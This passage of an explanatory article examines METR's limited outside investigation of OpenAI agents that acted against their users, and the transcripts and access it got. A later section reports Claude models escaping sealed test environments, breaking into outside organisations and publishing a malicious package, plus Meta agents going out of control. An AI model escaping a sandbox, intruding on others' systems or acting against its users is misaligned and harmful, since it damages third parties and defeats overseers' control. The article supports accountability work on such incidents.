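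Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, rejects the idea that trade secrets justify such tight limits. She points out that outsiders can examine nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property. Mother Jones objects to the short time on site and the reliance on AI, and calls the result "not exactly a complete study".

METR had described a fuller investigation shortly before this one began. It wanted outsiders to be able to establish both what happened and how training had produced the behaviour. The table compares METR's list, as The Decoder reports it, with what the investigators got.

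| METR's list | The August investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | Nearly complete transcripts for one week |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| For a deeper study, retraining without parts of the data to see what changes | Outside the agreed scope |
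| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

The investigation did best on transcripts and interviews, which show what the agents did, and worst on the causes. Its scope also excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, although METR's May 2026 report had documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions. The public therefore learned a great deal about what happened in one week but little about how likely it is to happen again.

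Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement as an excellent precedent. They think bringing in outsiders early, while the company is still working out what happened, is very valuable, and they credit OpenAI with sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and answering questions at a busy time. Early access can also secure evidence before staff forget details or routine deletion removes records. METR's proposal had already allowed for narrower first investigations to establish basic facts quickly.

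This is a good defence of the August investigation as a first stage, but a weaker defence of stopping there. OpenAI's report covers the earlier and later events, but the investigators did not see it before publication, and confirming it was outside their scope. The public therefore depends more heavily on OpenAI's account of these events, which outsiders examined least.

METR's investigators knew that harsh findings might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They say this also affected some decisions about the report's wording and redactions, but that they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to the records would not have to worry that a finding might keep them from being invited back.

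### Break-ins during other companies' tests

Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents. According to Tom's Guide, Claude models reached the internet from supposedly sealed test environments and then entered outside organisations' systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests went back to April and that Anthropic disclosed the break-ins on 30 July. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The Indian Express says that Meta has also reported agents going out of control, on a smaller scale than OpenAI's.

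Hugging Face announced that it had been broken into, and the developer only later recognised the agents as its own. In Anthropic's cases, Anthropic itself told the public about the break-ins. This makes it easier to match the records, because Anthropic can start from the transcript and tell each victim when and where to look. But the victim must still have its logs, which for the earliest tests would date from April.

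If an outside contractor runs a test, it may hold part of the record, such as how it set up the environment and which connections it meant to block. The developer's transcripts may show that a model reached a real company, but not whether the environment was meant to allow that connection. METR is now investigating Anthropic's incidents, and it will need the records of the test environments as well as the transcripts to tell whether the environment was set up wrongly or the model got around a working barrier.
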